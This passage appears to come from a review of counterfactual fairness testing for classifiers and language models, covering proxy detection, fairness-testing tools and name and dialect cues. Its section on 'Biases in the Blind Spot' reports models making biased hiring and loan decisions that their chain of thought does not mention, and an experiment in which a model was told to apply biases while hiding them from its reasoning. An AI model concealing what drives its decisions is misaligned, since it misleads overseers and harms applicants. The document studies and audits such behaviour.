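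A gap of zero can be just as misleading. On a small German credit dataset, one of the sex classifiers labelled everyone a man. That left no correctly labelled women to test, and the reported flip gap was 0.00 for all ten models. Even with a better classifier, an average over all refused women could hide a penalty that affects only a few of them, such as the 50 members of the engineering network.

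The method is more useful for finding possible proxies than for confirming them. For every changed input, Cornacchia and colleagues record the change in each feature and the change in the predicted probability of being male, then rank the features by the correlation between the two. On the reduced Adult data, longer working hours went with a higher predicted probability of being male, and clerical work with a lower one. A tester can then change each of the top-ranked features separately.

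### Comparing the explanations that each group receives

PreCoF, short for Predictive Counterfactual Fairness, changes each feature separately from the start. Goethals and colleagues train a model without the protected attribute and take everyone who receives the unfavourable prediction. They replace one feature at a time with a set of standard values, up to ten common values for a category and the deciles for a number, and note whether any replacement flips the decision. For each feature j,

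PreCoF(j) = share of rejected people in the protected group whom changing j alone would rescue − the same share in the other group

Their toy example has ten pupils and a model that predicts failure for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ score. It predicts that four girls and three boys will fail. Moving to School 1 would change the prediction to a pass for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so school scores 4/4 − 1/3, or two-thirds. Hobbies correlate with sex more strongly than anything else in the data, since only girls dance or play music and only boys play football or basketball. Ranking features by correlation would therefore put hobbies first, but here they score zero because the model ignores them.

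On the Adult data, marital status had the highest score for women, and "husband" was among the values that would most often have changed their unfavourable predictions to favourable ones. Sex was not an input to the model, so this is fairly direct evidence that the model used a proxy for it. Removing marital status made little difference to the overall disparity, presumably because other features carried much of the same information. The gap between the shares of men and women with a favourable prediction was 17.0 percentage points with sex included, 17.1 without it, and 16.8 without sex or marital status.

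In a dataset of school pupils, girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. A model trained without sex predicted success for girls at a rate 11.5 percentage points lower than for boys, compared with 4.3 points when sex was included. PreCoF identified school as the main reason. In law-school data it identified the admission test score, and removing that feature cut the gap between White and other applicants from 14.3 to 7.5 points while barely reducing accuracy. Goethals and colleagues present the score as the start of a debate about whether using it is justified, and don't conclude that its use is discriminatory. Their claim is more modest and more defensible than the one Cornacchia and colleagues make for flip gaps.

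PreCoF's main weakness is that it changes only one feature at a time. One boy in the toy example attends School 2 and also has a low IQ score, so no single change reverses his prediction and he counts towards no feature. The same problem can affect a whole group. In data on reoffending, every feature appeared less often in the explanations for African-American defendants than in those for other defendants, because the model's predictions for African-American defendants were further from the threshold and a single change was less often enough to reverse them. Their low scores are therefore not evidence that the model is fair.

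### Searching for suspects in text

A CV or personal statement has no fixed list of columns to check, but a pronoun, a club or a turn of phrase in it may suggest the applicant's sex or ethnicity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models both to propose candidate features and to test them. It looks for influences that a model leaves out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer.

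The procedure first sorts the applications into ten clusters and gives three from each to a language model, which proposes concepts that might sway a biased reader. The model also writes instructions for adding each concept to an application and removing it. Another model uses these instructions to write pairs of applications, one with more of the concept and one with less, and the model under test accepts or rejects each version. The procedure keeps a concept if decisions flip significantly more often in one direction than the other, by McNemar's test with a correction for the number of concepts. It discards a concept if the tested model cites it as a factor in its reasoning in more than 30% of the relevant responses.

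The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The tasks were choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans and admitting students, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications each. They found 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. The table shows the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points, with the number of models affected in brackets.

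| Task | In favour of women | In favour of ethnic or religious minorities | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.8–5.1 (5) | 2.7–5.1 (5) | Spanish: 4.0 (1) |
| Loans | 1.5–2.8 (5) | 2.0–6.0 (2) | Good English: 2.1–4.8 (3); formal tone: 3.3–4.4 (2) |
| Admissions | 2.6–6.0 (3) | 2.6–5.8 (4) | None |

Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the figure as a possible sign of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and as a strong income when it described him as African American. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias against these groups, but have no direct evidence for this. The search often produced the same idea several times, so there are fewer than 52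 distinct effects. The hiring results, for example, include six versions of gender.

The language effects are the best argument for an automated search, since an auditor with a standard list of demographic groups would probably not have tested for them. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved fewer loans when the application contained grammatical errors, even though the finances were identical. Either feature could be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin, but the search shows only that these features affect decisions.

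A follow-up experiment tried to separate language skill from ethnicity by adding fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 CVs. Across four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French by at most 2.0 and German by at most 1.0, while the effect of Mandarin ranged from zero to 5.5 points. This pattern fits an ethnic or cultural association better than a general preference for multilingual candidates. But none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and QwQ-32B, the model that showed the original effect, was not among the four.

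The search discards concepts cited in a model's reasoning, which is a serious limitation for a tester looking for proxies, because a stated influence can be as unfair as a hidden one. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects, but the search left it out because it was cited in 79% of the model's reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast has no reported effects in admissions, but this doesn't show that it is free of racial bias. Race came up so often in its responses that the search dropped the "perceived minority" concept before testing it.

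### Edits that change too much

An edit can change more than the concept it is meant to test. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model rate up to 100 pairs for each concept on a five-point scale, and kept the concept only if at least 75% of the pairs scored 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 65% of the hiring concepts. In one typical failure, the "elite school" edit gave one applicant a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other a two-year degree from a community college, so the degree level changed along with the prestige. An edit meant to signal age also changed the length and depth of the applicant's experience.

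Removing such edits was right, but it leaves those suspicions untested. Some of the most plausible proxies, such as a long work history, which can suggest age, are also the hardest to change without altering the applicant's qualifications.

The filter is also imperfect. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and 80% of these ratings were within one point of the model's, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. Some questionable edits got through. For example, the Spanish edit sometimes added experience in bilingual education or technical translation as well as the language, so part of QwQ-32B's 4-point preference may have been for the extra experience.

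### Effects whose intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter significance test. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from unrelated applicants, whereas the significance test takes into account that the decisions are paired.

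Ignoring the pairing can make an interval much wider. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and accepts about half of all applications. In 40 pairs it accepts only the version with the concept, and in 10 pairs only the version without it, a net shift of 3 percentage points. The interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points if the calculation accounts for the pairing, and from about −1.4 to 7.4 if it doesn't. The 67% is therefore weak evidence that the other 17 effects are noise, and intervals suited to paired data would better show how large the effects are.

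To check how much the search misses, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases to loan decisions and keep them out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and got the direction right each time. But the researchers had chosen the biases from concepts that the search had already proposed, so the experiment didn't measure how many proxies the search fails to propose.

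## Changing records made of numbers and categories

Editing a table is easy: the tester overwrites one cell and runs the model again. The difficulty is that the other cells may no longer fit the new value. A procedure that allows for this has five steps:

1. Choose the feature and the values it will take. If it has more than two possible values, as country of birth does, list the alternatives before seeing any results.
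2. Decide which other features have to change along with it, and write down the rule.
3. Reject any changed input that describes an impossible person, and count the rejections.
4. Run the model on the base input and the changed input with the same settings.
5. Store both records and both outputs together as a pair.

### Records that cannot exist

An invented record in the format of the Adult census data might describe a married 42-year-old manager, with "male" under sex and "husband" under relationship. Changing only "male" to "female" produces a female husband, which makes no sense under the 1994 census coding. The model will still return a prediction, but its training data contained almost no examples of such a person.

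Suppose one model ignores the sex column and gives husbands a score of 0.60 and wives 0.50. A second model gives every spouse 0.60 and deducts 0.10 from women. The two models return identical scores for every real husband and wife. But if a tester changes only the sex in a husband's record to female, the score stays the same in the first model and falls by 0.10 in the second. If the tester also changes "husband" to "wife", the score falls by 0.10 in both models, which is how much lower they score wives than husbands in actual use.

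"Wife" implies "female" by definition, so a short list of rules can handle that link. Other links are only tendencies. Men are taller than women on average, but some women are 185 cm tall, so a tester who changes the sex in a tall man's record doesn't have to reduce the height. As with income in the loan example, the choice depends on whether the test is meant to include the consequences of the protected attribute.

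In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) calculate the mutual information between the feature under test and every other feature, and change the feature alone if no value exceeds 0.1. (They appear to use natural logarithms, which would make the threshold about 0.14 bits.) In the Adult data, the mutual information between sex and relationship is 0.27, so other features have to change with sex. Race has a mutual information of at most 0.1 with any other feature, so they change it alone.

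For features strongly linked to sex, one method trains a neural network to compress each record into a code, while a second network is trained to predict the person's sex from that code. The first network learns to remove information about sex from the code. It then rebuilds the record from the code and the changed value for sex, adjusting the linked features to match.

To check the results, Dahal and Kacker mined the data for rules about which values occur together. When they changed sex in the Adult data, 99.8% of the resulting records satisfied the rules. The figure was 83% for a diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes it. An older type of neural network reached 100% but altered the records more.

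The threshold worked badly on a German credit dataset. Neither sex nor age shared more than 0.04 of mutual information with any other feature, so the method changed them alone, and only 45% and 43% of the changed records satisfied the mined rules. One possible reason is that mutual information between pairs of features misses links among three or more. Another is that the dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of the rules may reflect chance.

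Mined rules also don't distinguish impossible records from rare ones. A filter that rejects every unusual record removes the people the model had the least data about, for whom unfair predictions may be more likely. It is safer to reject only contradictory records and report results for unusual ones separately.

### Redrawing a feature from the population

Instead of choosing the new value, the tester can draw it at random. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define the influence of a feature i as

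influence(i) = Q(actual records) − Q(records with feature i redrawn from the population)

Q is the quantity the tester wants to explain, such as the share of women a model approves or the gap between men and women. In the paper's example, a removals company uses a model that approves 20% of female applicants. Redrawing each woman's sex leaves that share unchanged, while redrawing her ability to lift weights increases women's hiring by 20%. The model therefore uses lifting ability, even though its decisions correlate with sex.

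A test can redraw several features at once, which matters when no single feature is enough to change a decision. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and well paid. For someone young and badly paid, redrawing either age or income alone never changes the decision. If 20% of the population is old and well paid, redrawing both together changes the decision 20% of the time. Datta and colleagues divide this joint influence among the features using the Shapley value, which averages what each feature adds over every order of redrawing. Here age and income get 10 percentage points each.

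Joint influence was common. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the Adult data, and for more than half of them, no single feature influenced the model's decision.

Redrawing a feature breaks its links to the rest of the record by design, so it routinely produces impossible people. About a third of the people in the Adult data are women, so redrawing sex makes about one husband in three female. Drawing sex and relationship together from the same real person avoids this, but the new pair may still contradict the record's marital status.

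### Searching for records that flip

Software engineers treat unfairness as a bug and search for inputs that expose it. They call a record a *discriminatory input* if changing only the protected attribute flips the decision. A program can generate records to test by combining allowed values, so the search doesn't have to start from real people's records.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, invent them at random. Their tool, Themis, estimates the *causal discrimination score*, the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory. It draws a value for every feature, with each allowed value equally likely, and then tries every other value of the protected attribute. If any of them flips the decision, the record counts. Themis stops when the margin of error,

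z × √(p(1 − p) / r),

is small enough, where p is the share found so far, r is the number of records tried and z depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence and a margin of 5 points, a share of 11% takes about 260 records.

One model they tested was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but its causal discrimination score was 11.27%. The difference in rates was small because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. When sex, race and marital status could all change, the score rose to 77.2%. But adding attributes can never lower the score, because a record counts if any combination of changes flips its prediction, so scores for one and three attributes are not comparable.

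Random sampling is slow when discriminatory inputs are rare, so *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) uses it only to find starting points. Small changes to an input usually have little effect on a model's output, so the neighbours of a discriminatory input are often discriminatory too. The paper's tool, Aequitas, takes each discriminatory input, moves one unprotected feature up or down a step, and tests again whether changing the protected attribute changes the prediction. In its most elaborate version, it learns which features and directions have led to discriminatory inputs and tries them more often. On a classifier called Fair SVM, 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, compared with 3.5% for random sampling.

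*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents ADF, a tool that chooses each step using the gradient, the rate at which a neural network's output changes with each feature. ADF starts from varied real records and changes unprotected features in the direction that pushes the predictions for the two versions of a person apart, until the decision flips. It then searches for more cases nearby by making changes that should barely affect the output. On tabular data, ADF generated about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier methods.

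Later tools search in different ways. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) describes ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search near the cases it finds. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also measures how much discrimination an input reveals. It groups the model's outputs into clusters and looks for inputs that produce more clusters.

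### Why the number of cases found is not a rate

Udeshi and colleagues also drew large random samples to estimate what share of all possible inputs were discriminatory. For six models that predict income, the table compares these estimates with the results of the search.

| Income model | Discriminatory share of all possible inputs (estimate) | Discriminatory share of inputs generated by Aequitas |
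|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.9% | 70.3% |
| Ensemble | 7.7% | 37.9% |
| Random forest | 8.8% | 35.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Neural network | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Standard SVM | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Fair SVM does by far the worst in the search, even though the ensemble and the random forest each have at least twice its share of discriminatory inputs. Fair SVM's discriminatory inputs may lie closer together, which would make the rest easy to find once the search has found one.

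Neither column shows how often real applicants are affected. Suppose 40,000 of a million possible records (4%) are discriminatory, but real applicants only ever have 5,000 of those million combinations. The flip rate among applicants could then be anything from zero to 100%. To estimate it, the tester has to draw a random sample of actual applications and change those. If the predictions for 12 out of 1,000 flip, the estimate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%.

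Galhotra and colleagues recognise the problem and define "apparent discrimination" as the same score calculated over a realistic set of inputs, though they didn't measure it in their experiments. They also warn that using only realistic inputs may hide discrimination, which is a reasonable concern if the pool of applicants might change, for example when a lender enters a new market.

One discriminatory input refutes the claim that a model never uses sex, provided the record describes a possible person. Finding none is weaker evidence. Udeshi and colleagues argue that the model is then fair with high probability. If 1% of all possible inputs were discriminatory, 1,000 random draws would almost certainly find at least one. But the draws could easily miss a small group of real applicants whose records make up only one in a million possible inputs. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of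 Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes that testing can find counter-examples but can't prove fairness, which requires a mathematical analysis of the model.

### Attempts to find realistic cases

To keep its records valid, ADF uses a "clip" function that keeps each value within its permitted range. This would prevent an age of 400, but not a record that lists someone as both female and a husband. *Latent Imitator* (2023) aims for discriminatory inputs that resemble the population, and lists measures of resemblance such as the distance from a generated record to the nearest real one. These measures are useful for comparing generators, but a set of records with a good average can still include some impossible people. Dahal and Kacker add that methods for generating natural records still tend to create the second record in each pair by changing only the protected attribute, so that record may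 be unrealistic even when the first is realistic.

Much of the field still measures success by the number of cases found. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) presents a way to improve existing generators. The method infers a causal graph from the data and picks the unprotected feature that the protected attribute affects most. Du and Chen tested it with six generators on eight datasets. It improved the results in 93% of 1,296 combinations of data, model, generator and measure, and found up to 420 more cases.

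These extra cases need careful interpretation because Du and Chen also widen the definition of a discriminatory input, letting the two records in a pair differ in the selected feature as well as the protected attribute. If age and marital status both change, the prediction may flip because of marital status alone. Such a pair could reveal that the model uses a proxy, but it doesn't show that the model uses age. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) criticizes search methods more broadly for typically reporting that discriminatory cases exist without testing whether the disparity between groups is statistically significant.

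### Measuring the effect of very small changes

A tester with access to the inside of a model can avoid creating changed inputs altogether. The derivative of the prediction with respect to a feature estimates how far the prediction would move if the feature changed slightly. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, combine it with the derivative of a second model, A, which they train to predict the protected attribute from the same features:

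prediction sensitivity = Σ |∂A/∂xᵢ| × |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Here F is the model under test, and the sum runs over all features. Suppose a small increase in income changes a loan prediction at a rate of 0.30 and the prediction of race at a rate of 0.10. For a score describing the applicant's district, the rates are 0.20 and 0.60. Income contributes 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and district contributes 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, for a total of 0.15. District contributes more because it is more predictive of race, even though income has a larger effect on the loan prediction.

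The calculation doesn't require anyone's race once the second model has been trained, so an organisation can run it on every prediction and have a person review unusually high values. Outside auditors usually can't use it because they can't see the derivatives. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a high result also doesn't show which group the model favours.

Maughan and colleagues accept that the measure can raise false alarms, since features may correlate with race without being caused by it. They argue that it won't miss violations if the second model captures the correlations, but the derivatives must also describe the model well. For example, a model that deducts 12 points above some cut-off has a derivative of zero on both sides of it. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, warned that sensitivity can be low for one person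 and very high for someone slightly different. Derivatives also suit categories poorly, because there is no small step from "husband" to "wife".

*Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared a version of the measure with human judgements. One model predicted people's occupations from short biographies and another labelled online comments as toxic. For each model, at least three annotators judged whether each of 900 predictions looked biased by gender. The best version of the measure had a correlation of 0.44 with the majority judgement for occupations and 0.37 for toxicity. Swapping gendered words, such as "she" for "he", and measuring the shift in the prediction gave correlations of 0.33 and 0.21.

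Most of the improvement came from the model that predicted gender, which could detect words that suggest gender without stating it. When the researchers used a fixed list of gendered words instead, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.23, hardly better than with swapping. The researchers chose only wrong predictions, 900 for each set, because these were more likely to look biased. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

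Closer agreement with people doesn't necessarily make the measure better at detecting the use of gender. The annotators saw one biography and one prediction, so they could recognise a stereotype, such as a woman with medical training labelled a nurse. They couldn't know whether the model would have given a man with the same biography the same label, which the gender swap directly tests.

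## Changing names, dialect and other signals in text and images

Free text has no column for race or sex, so a tester has to signal the group through the wording. Researchers call this signal a *cue*, which can be a name, phrase, dialect or image detail. A cue nearly always conveys other information as well. For example, a first name also suggests an age and a social class, and a dialect changes the grammar of the whole text.

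### From swapped words to swapped sentences

Early tests swapped one word for another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied models that estimate how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. One model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The researchers took a list of 50 identity terms, swapped the terms in each comment for others on the list, and averaged the size of the shifts:

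gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

Like prediction sensitivity, this measure ignores signs, so it doesn't show which group the model favours.

Some swaps should change the score, because "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues expected fewer such pairs among comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, so they focused on those comments. Swapping one word also fails when other words in the sentence depend on it. Turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", for example, takes two changes. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity terms. All these swaps change whom a text mentions, so they provide little evidence about how a model treats the person who wrote it.

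In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced a pronoun in each of 4,000 online comments with the names of controversial public figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in toxicity score between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring names averaged just over 0.10 per comment. Among comments labelled toxic with either the pronoun or the name, 10% to 40% got that label in only one version, depending on the threshold. Famous names carry reputations, and "he is like Hitler" should not score the same as "he is like Gandhi", so these figures don't measure bias against a group. But they show that a model can react to an individual name, which is a problem for any test that uses one name to represent a whole group.

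The result can also depend on which sentences the tester uses, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, repeat the swap on variations of each sentence. A language model replaces up to three words with plausible alternatives, and the tester swaps the gendered word in every variation. The variations don't have to keep the original meaning, because the test compares each one only with its own swapped copy.

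They applied this to 34 cases from film reviews in which a direct swap had barely changed a model's sentiment score, and generated 2.3 million variations. Only two of the original sentences contained "actor". Changing it to "actress" slightly lowered their average score, but the same change raised the average over 141,780 variations. Two sentences were clearly too few, but the variations derived from them are far from independent and may not resemble the reviews the model will process in use.

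### Five kinds of cue

The table lists the usual ways to signal a group in text, with the main side effects and a way to check for them.

| Cue | Example | What else it can change | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "The applicant is a Black woman" | Draws unusual attention to race or sex | Add a version with no statement |
| Name | Jamal for Greg | Apparent class, age, religion or foreignness | Ask people what each name suggests |
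| Pronoun | "She" for "he" | Grammar, and consistency with other gendered words | Search for leftover gendered words |
| Dialect | "I been having tremors" | Formality, apparent education and region | Have a native speaker read every rewrite |
| Earlier conversation | A past chat with the same user | Length, topic and tone | Match these between groups |

An explicit statement of identity is the most obvious cue and the least natural. Few White applicants mention their race on a CV, so a line saying "White" may be as odd as one saying "Black". If the tester compares only those two versions, either line could have caused a difference in the predictions. Adding a third version with no statement shows which one did. Explicit statements also make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.

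The correct pronoun swap depends on grammar. "Her" becomes "his" in "her work" but "him" in "I hired her", so a program that always picks "his" will put grammatical errors in the male version only. Titles and words such as "actress" have to change too. Some details have no neutral equivalent. If a CV says "captain of the women's football team", the tester has to decide whether to write "men's" in the male version, which may make the role sound more or less prestigious.

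Whether a prompt implies an identity through a name or states it directly can change results even when the model isn't making a decision. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five language models write self-descriptions as people from 15 demographic groups. Signalling the group with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", led to fewer stereotypical associations than stating it, as in "a Hispanic woman". This doesn't show which cue better exposes bias in decisions, because the models were imitating people rather than judging them.

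### What names signal

Many tests of hiring models use names, as the experiments on employers did. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the US which race they associated with various names. They answered "Black" 75% of the time when shown only a first name given mostly by Black mothers. Adding a surname common among Black Americans raised this to 82.5%, while adding one common among White Americans lowered it to 66.5%.

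Whether respondents recognised a name as Black also depended on class. In New York birth records for DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the children with each name had Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. When Gaddis divided the Black names into quarters by mothers' education, respondents recognised names in the lowest quarter 92% of the time and names in the highest 60% of the time. So a tester who chooses the names that signal race most clearly will tend to choose ones that also signal less education.

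Weaker names create the opposite problem, because a test may find no shift when the cue has failed to register. Gaddis describes three experiments on racial discrimination by employers that were run at about the same time, in many of the same cities, but reached different conclusions. One combined generic or White first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination. The experiments differed in other ways, but employers may not have perceived those applicants as Black.

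Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) measured the class signal directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, using 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. The gap in perceived class remained when the researchers stated the person's education, but it was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. Giving both versions of a CV the same degree from such a university may therefore weaken the class signal, although the test then covers only applicants with such degrees.

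Names signal age too. In Johfre's *What Age Is in a Name?* (2020), participants guessed on average that someone called Deloris was 67 and someone called Cayden 16. They also guessed younger ages for the Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment than for the White names. Part of that experiment's callback gap could therefore reflect age, although the work histories on the résumés would also have suggested an age. Birth records are a poor way to match names on age, because participants' guesses often differed from the real ages of people with those names. Johfre found that names only weakly signaled parents' education, so how strongly names signal class seems to depend on the names chosen and the question asked.

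Names can also signal foreignness, which complicates these tests. Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson (2016), in *Cultural Assimilation during the Age of Mass Migration*, used historical US census records to compare brothers in immigrant families. Those with more foreign names had less schooling, higher unemployment and lower earnings. The names may not have caused these differences, but a model trained on similar records could still learn to use a foreign name as a predictor. Standard name lists mix foreignness with race. For example, the lists used by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, include Shlomo, Kacper and Stavros among the White names, and Mamadou and Ibrahima among the Black ones.

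Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and sex. A test therefore needs several names per group. Suppose a model's average score varies between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the tester compares one name from each group, the choice of names alone adds a standard error of 0.02 × √2, or 0.028, however many CVs the model scores. With 50 names per group, this falls to 0.02 × √(2/50), or 0.004.

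Adding names averages out the quirks of individual names but does not remove associations that most of them share. If nearly all the Black names on a list suggest a lower class than the White names, using 50 of them confounds race with class as much as using one. To separate race from class, the tester has to choose names with similar class ratings, which may mean accepting a weaker signal of race.

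### Testing the same group with different cues

Tonneau and colleagues examined whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They used requests for advice on healthcare, pay and the law in which the user's race and sex should not affect the answer. One request, for example, describes unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The researchers expanded 501 prompts into 14,440 base inputs and signalled race in four ways:

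- **Name:** a short note before the request, written as if from the assistant's memory, gives the user's first name. There were three lists of 200 names.
- **Stated identity:** a similar note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.
- **Dialect:** a language model rewrites the request in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.
- **Earlier conversation:** the request follows a real exchange between a language model and a Black or White user.

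This produced 14.8 million prompts, which the researchers gave to two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They then calculated how similarly any two cues affected a model:

1. For each request, average the model's answers with the cue, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, or using the recommended salary in dollars.
2. Subtract the average answer to the same request without a cue. This gives one shift per request.
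3. Correlate the list of shifts for one cue with the list for another.
4. Average the correlations over the three models, using Fisher's z transformation, a standard way to average correlations.

A correlation near 1 means that both cues tend to shift the answer to a given request in the same direction, up or down.

| Lists of shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
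| Same group, different sets of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, name and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers much more than the race it signalled, partly because adding a name or a long conversation changes the prompt whichever group it signals. The low figure for dialect may also be partly noise, since each request had only one dialect version, whereas the shifts for names were averages over 100 names per race.

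A correlation ignores any gap that is the same for every request, so the 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated Black and White users equally. Suppose Black names shift three salary recommendations by +$1,000, +$3,000 and −$500, and White names shift them by +$2,000, +$4,000 and +$500. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the model recommends $1,000 less to the Black user every time.

To measure such gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. For dialect, they used the original request in standard English as the White version. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

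| Advice | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 | 0.993–1.077 |
| Legal | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 | 0.959–1.024 |
| Salary | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 | 0.999–1.018 |

In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. But in five of those eight, either the lowest or the highest ratio was within 1% of parity, so the difference was mostly between a gap and almost no gap. In the other three, the cues produced gaps of more than 1.5% in both directions. For example, GPT-5.2 ranged from 4.1% less likely to 2.4% more likely to tell Black users that the treatment they described was illegal, depending on the cue.

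The researchers also compared each cue's verdict with the majority verdict for the same task and model. A single cue's verdict differed from the majority 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex. The majority may be wrong, though, especially as three of the cues were name lists that nearly always gave similar results.

One reason for the disagreements is that the models rarely inferred race from some cues. When the researchers asked Llama and GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, both answered "Black" more than 99% of the time for users described as Black. They did so 5% to 36% of the time for Black names, 10% to 15% for dialect, and under 2% for earlier conversations. A small gap after an earlier conversation is therefore weak evidence about how these models treat users whose race is clear.

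But a cue can also affect answers when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet it recommended salaries 8% lower for requests written in it. The conversations also changed more than race, lengthening the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and raising its reading level by about five school grades.

A test with a single cue therefore supports a claim only about that cue. The OLMo result shows that the model recommends lower salaries for requests in African American Vernacular English, but not that it does so for Black users in general, many of whom don't write that way. A smaller gap for names wouldn't invalidate the dialect result, since people who use the dialect would still get the lower figure. Testers should choose cues that will appear when the model is in use, which are names and club memberships for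 a CV screener, and dialect and past conversations for a chat assistant. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the result for each, with the range, instead of a single average.

### Using language models to rewrite text

Changing a dialect means rewriting whole sentences, and testers now often use a language model to do it. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) sets four conditions for a rewrite that removes a reference to a group. It must be fluent, no longer refer to the group, have the same correct label as the original, and have a similar meaning. Deleting the reference often broke the grammar. On the easier texts where deletion worked, replacing words also worked 98.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the paper's language-model method. It therefore makes sense to use a language model only when simpler edits don't work.

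Tonneau and colleagues checked their dialect rewrites more thoroughly than most. The 14,440 requests were combinations of 546 translated phrases, so one native speaker could read every phrase and judge whether it kept the meaning, sounded natural and avoided stereotypes. Only two phrases needed correcting. A program confirmed that the rewrites kept every number, such as the duration of a symptom, and were nearly the same length as the originals.

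The rewrites replaced some place names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, which made those requests more informal as well as changing their dialect. The test also compared machine-written text with the original wording. Having the same model paraphrase the original in standard English would show how much rewriting alone affects the answers.

Some pipelines generate entire résumés. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, do this in two phases in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). A language model first writes résumés with no name, age or other personal details, some suited to the job and some not. They then instruct it to write several versions of each, adding personal characteristics but keeping the skills and experience the same. Including unsuitable candidates is a good idea because it can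 reveal a system that wrongly promotes people from a favoured group, as well as one that rejects good candidates.

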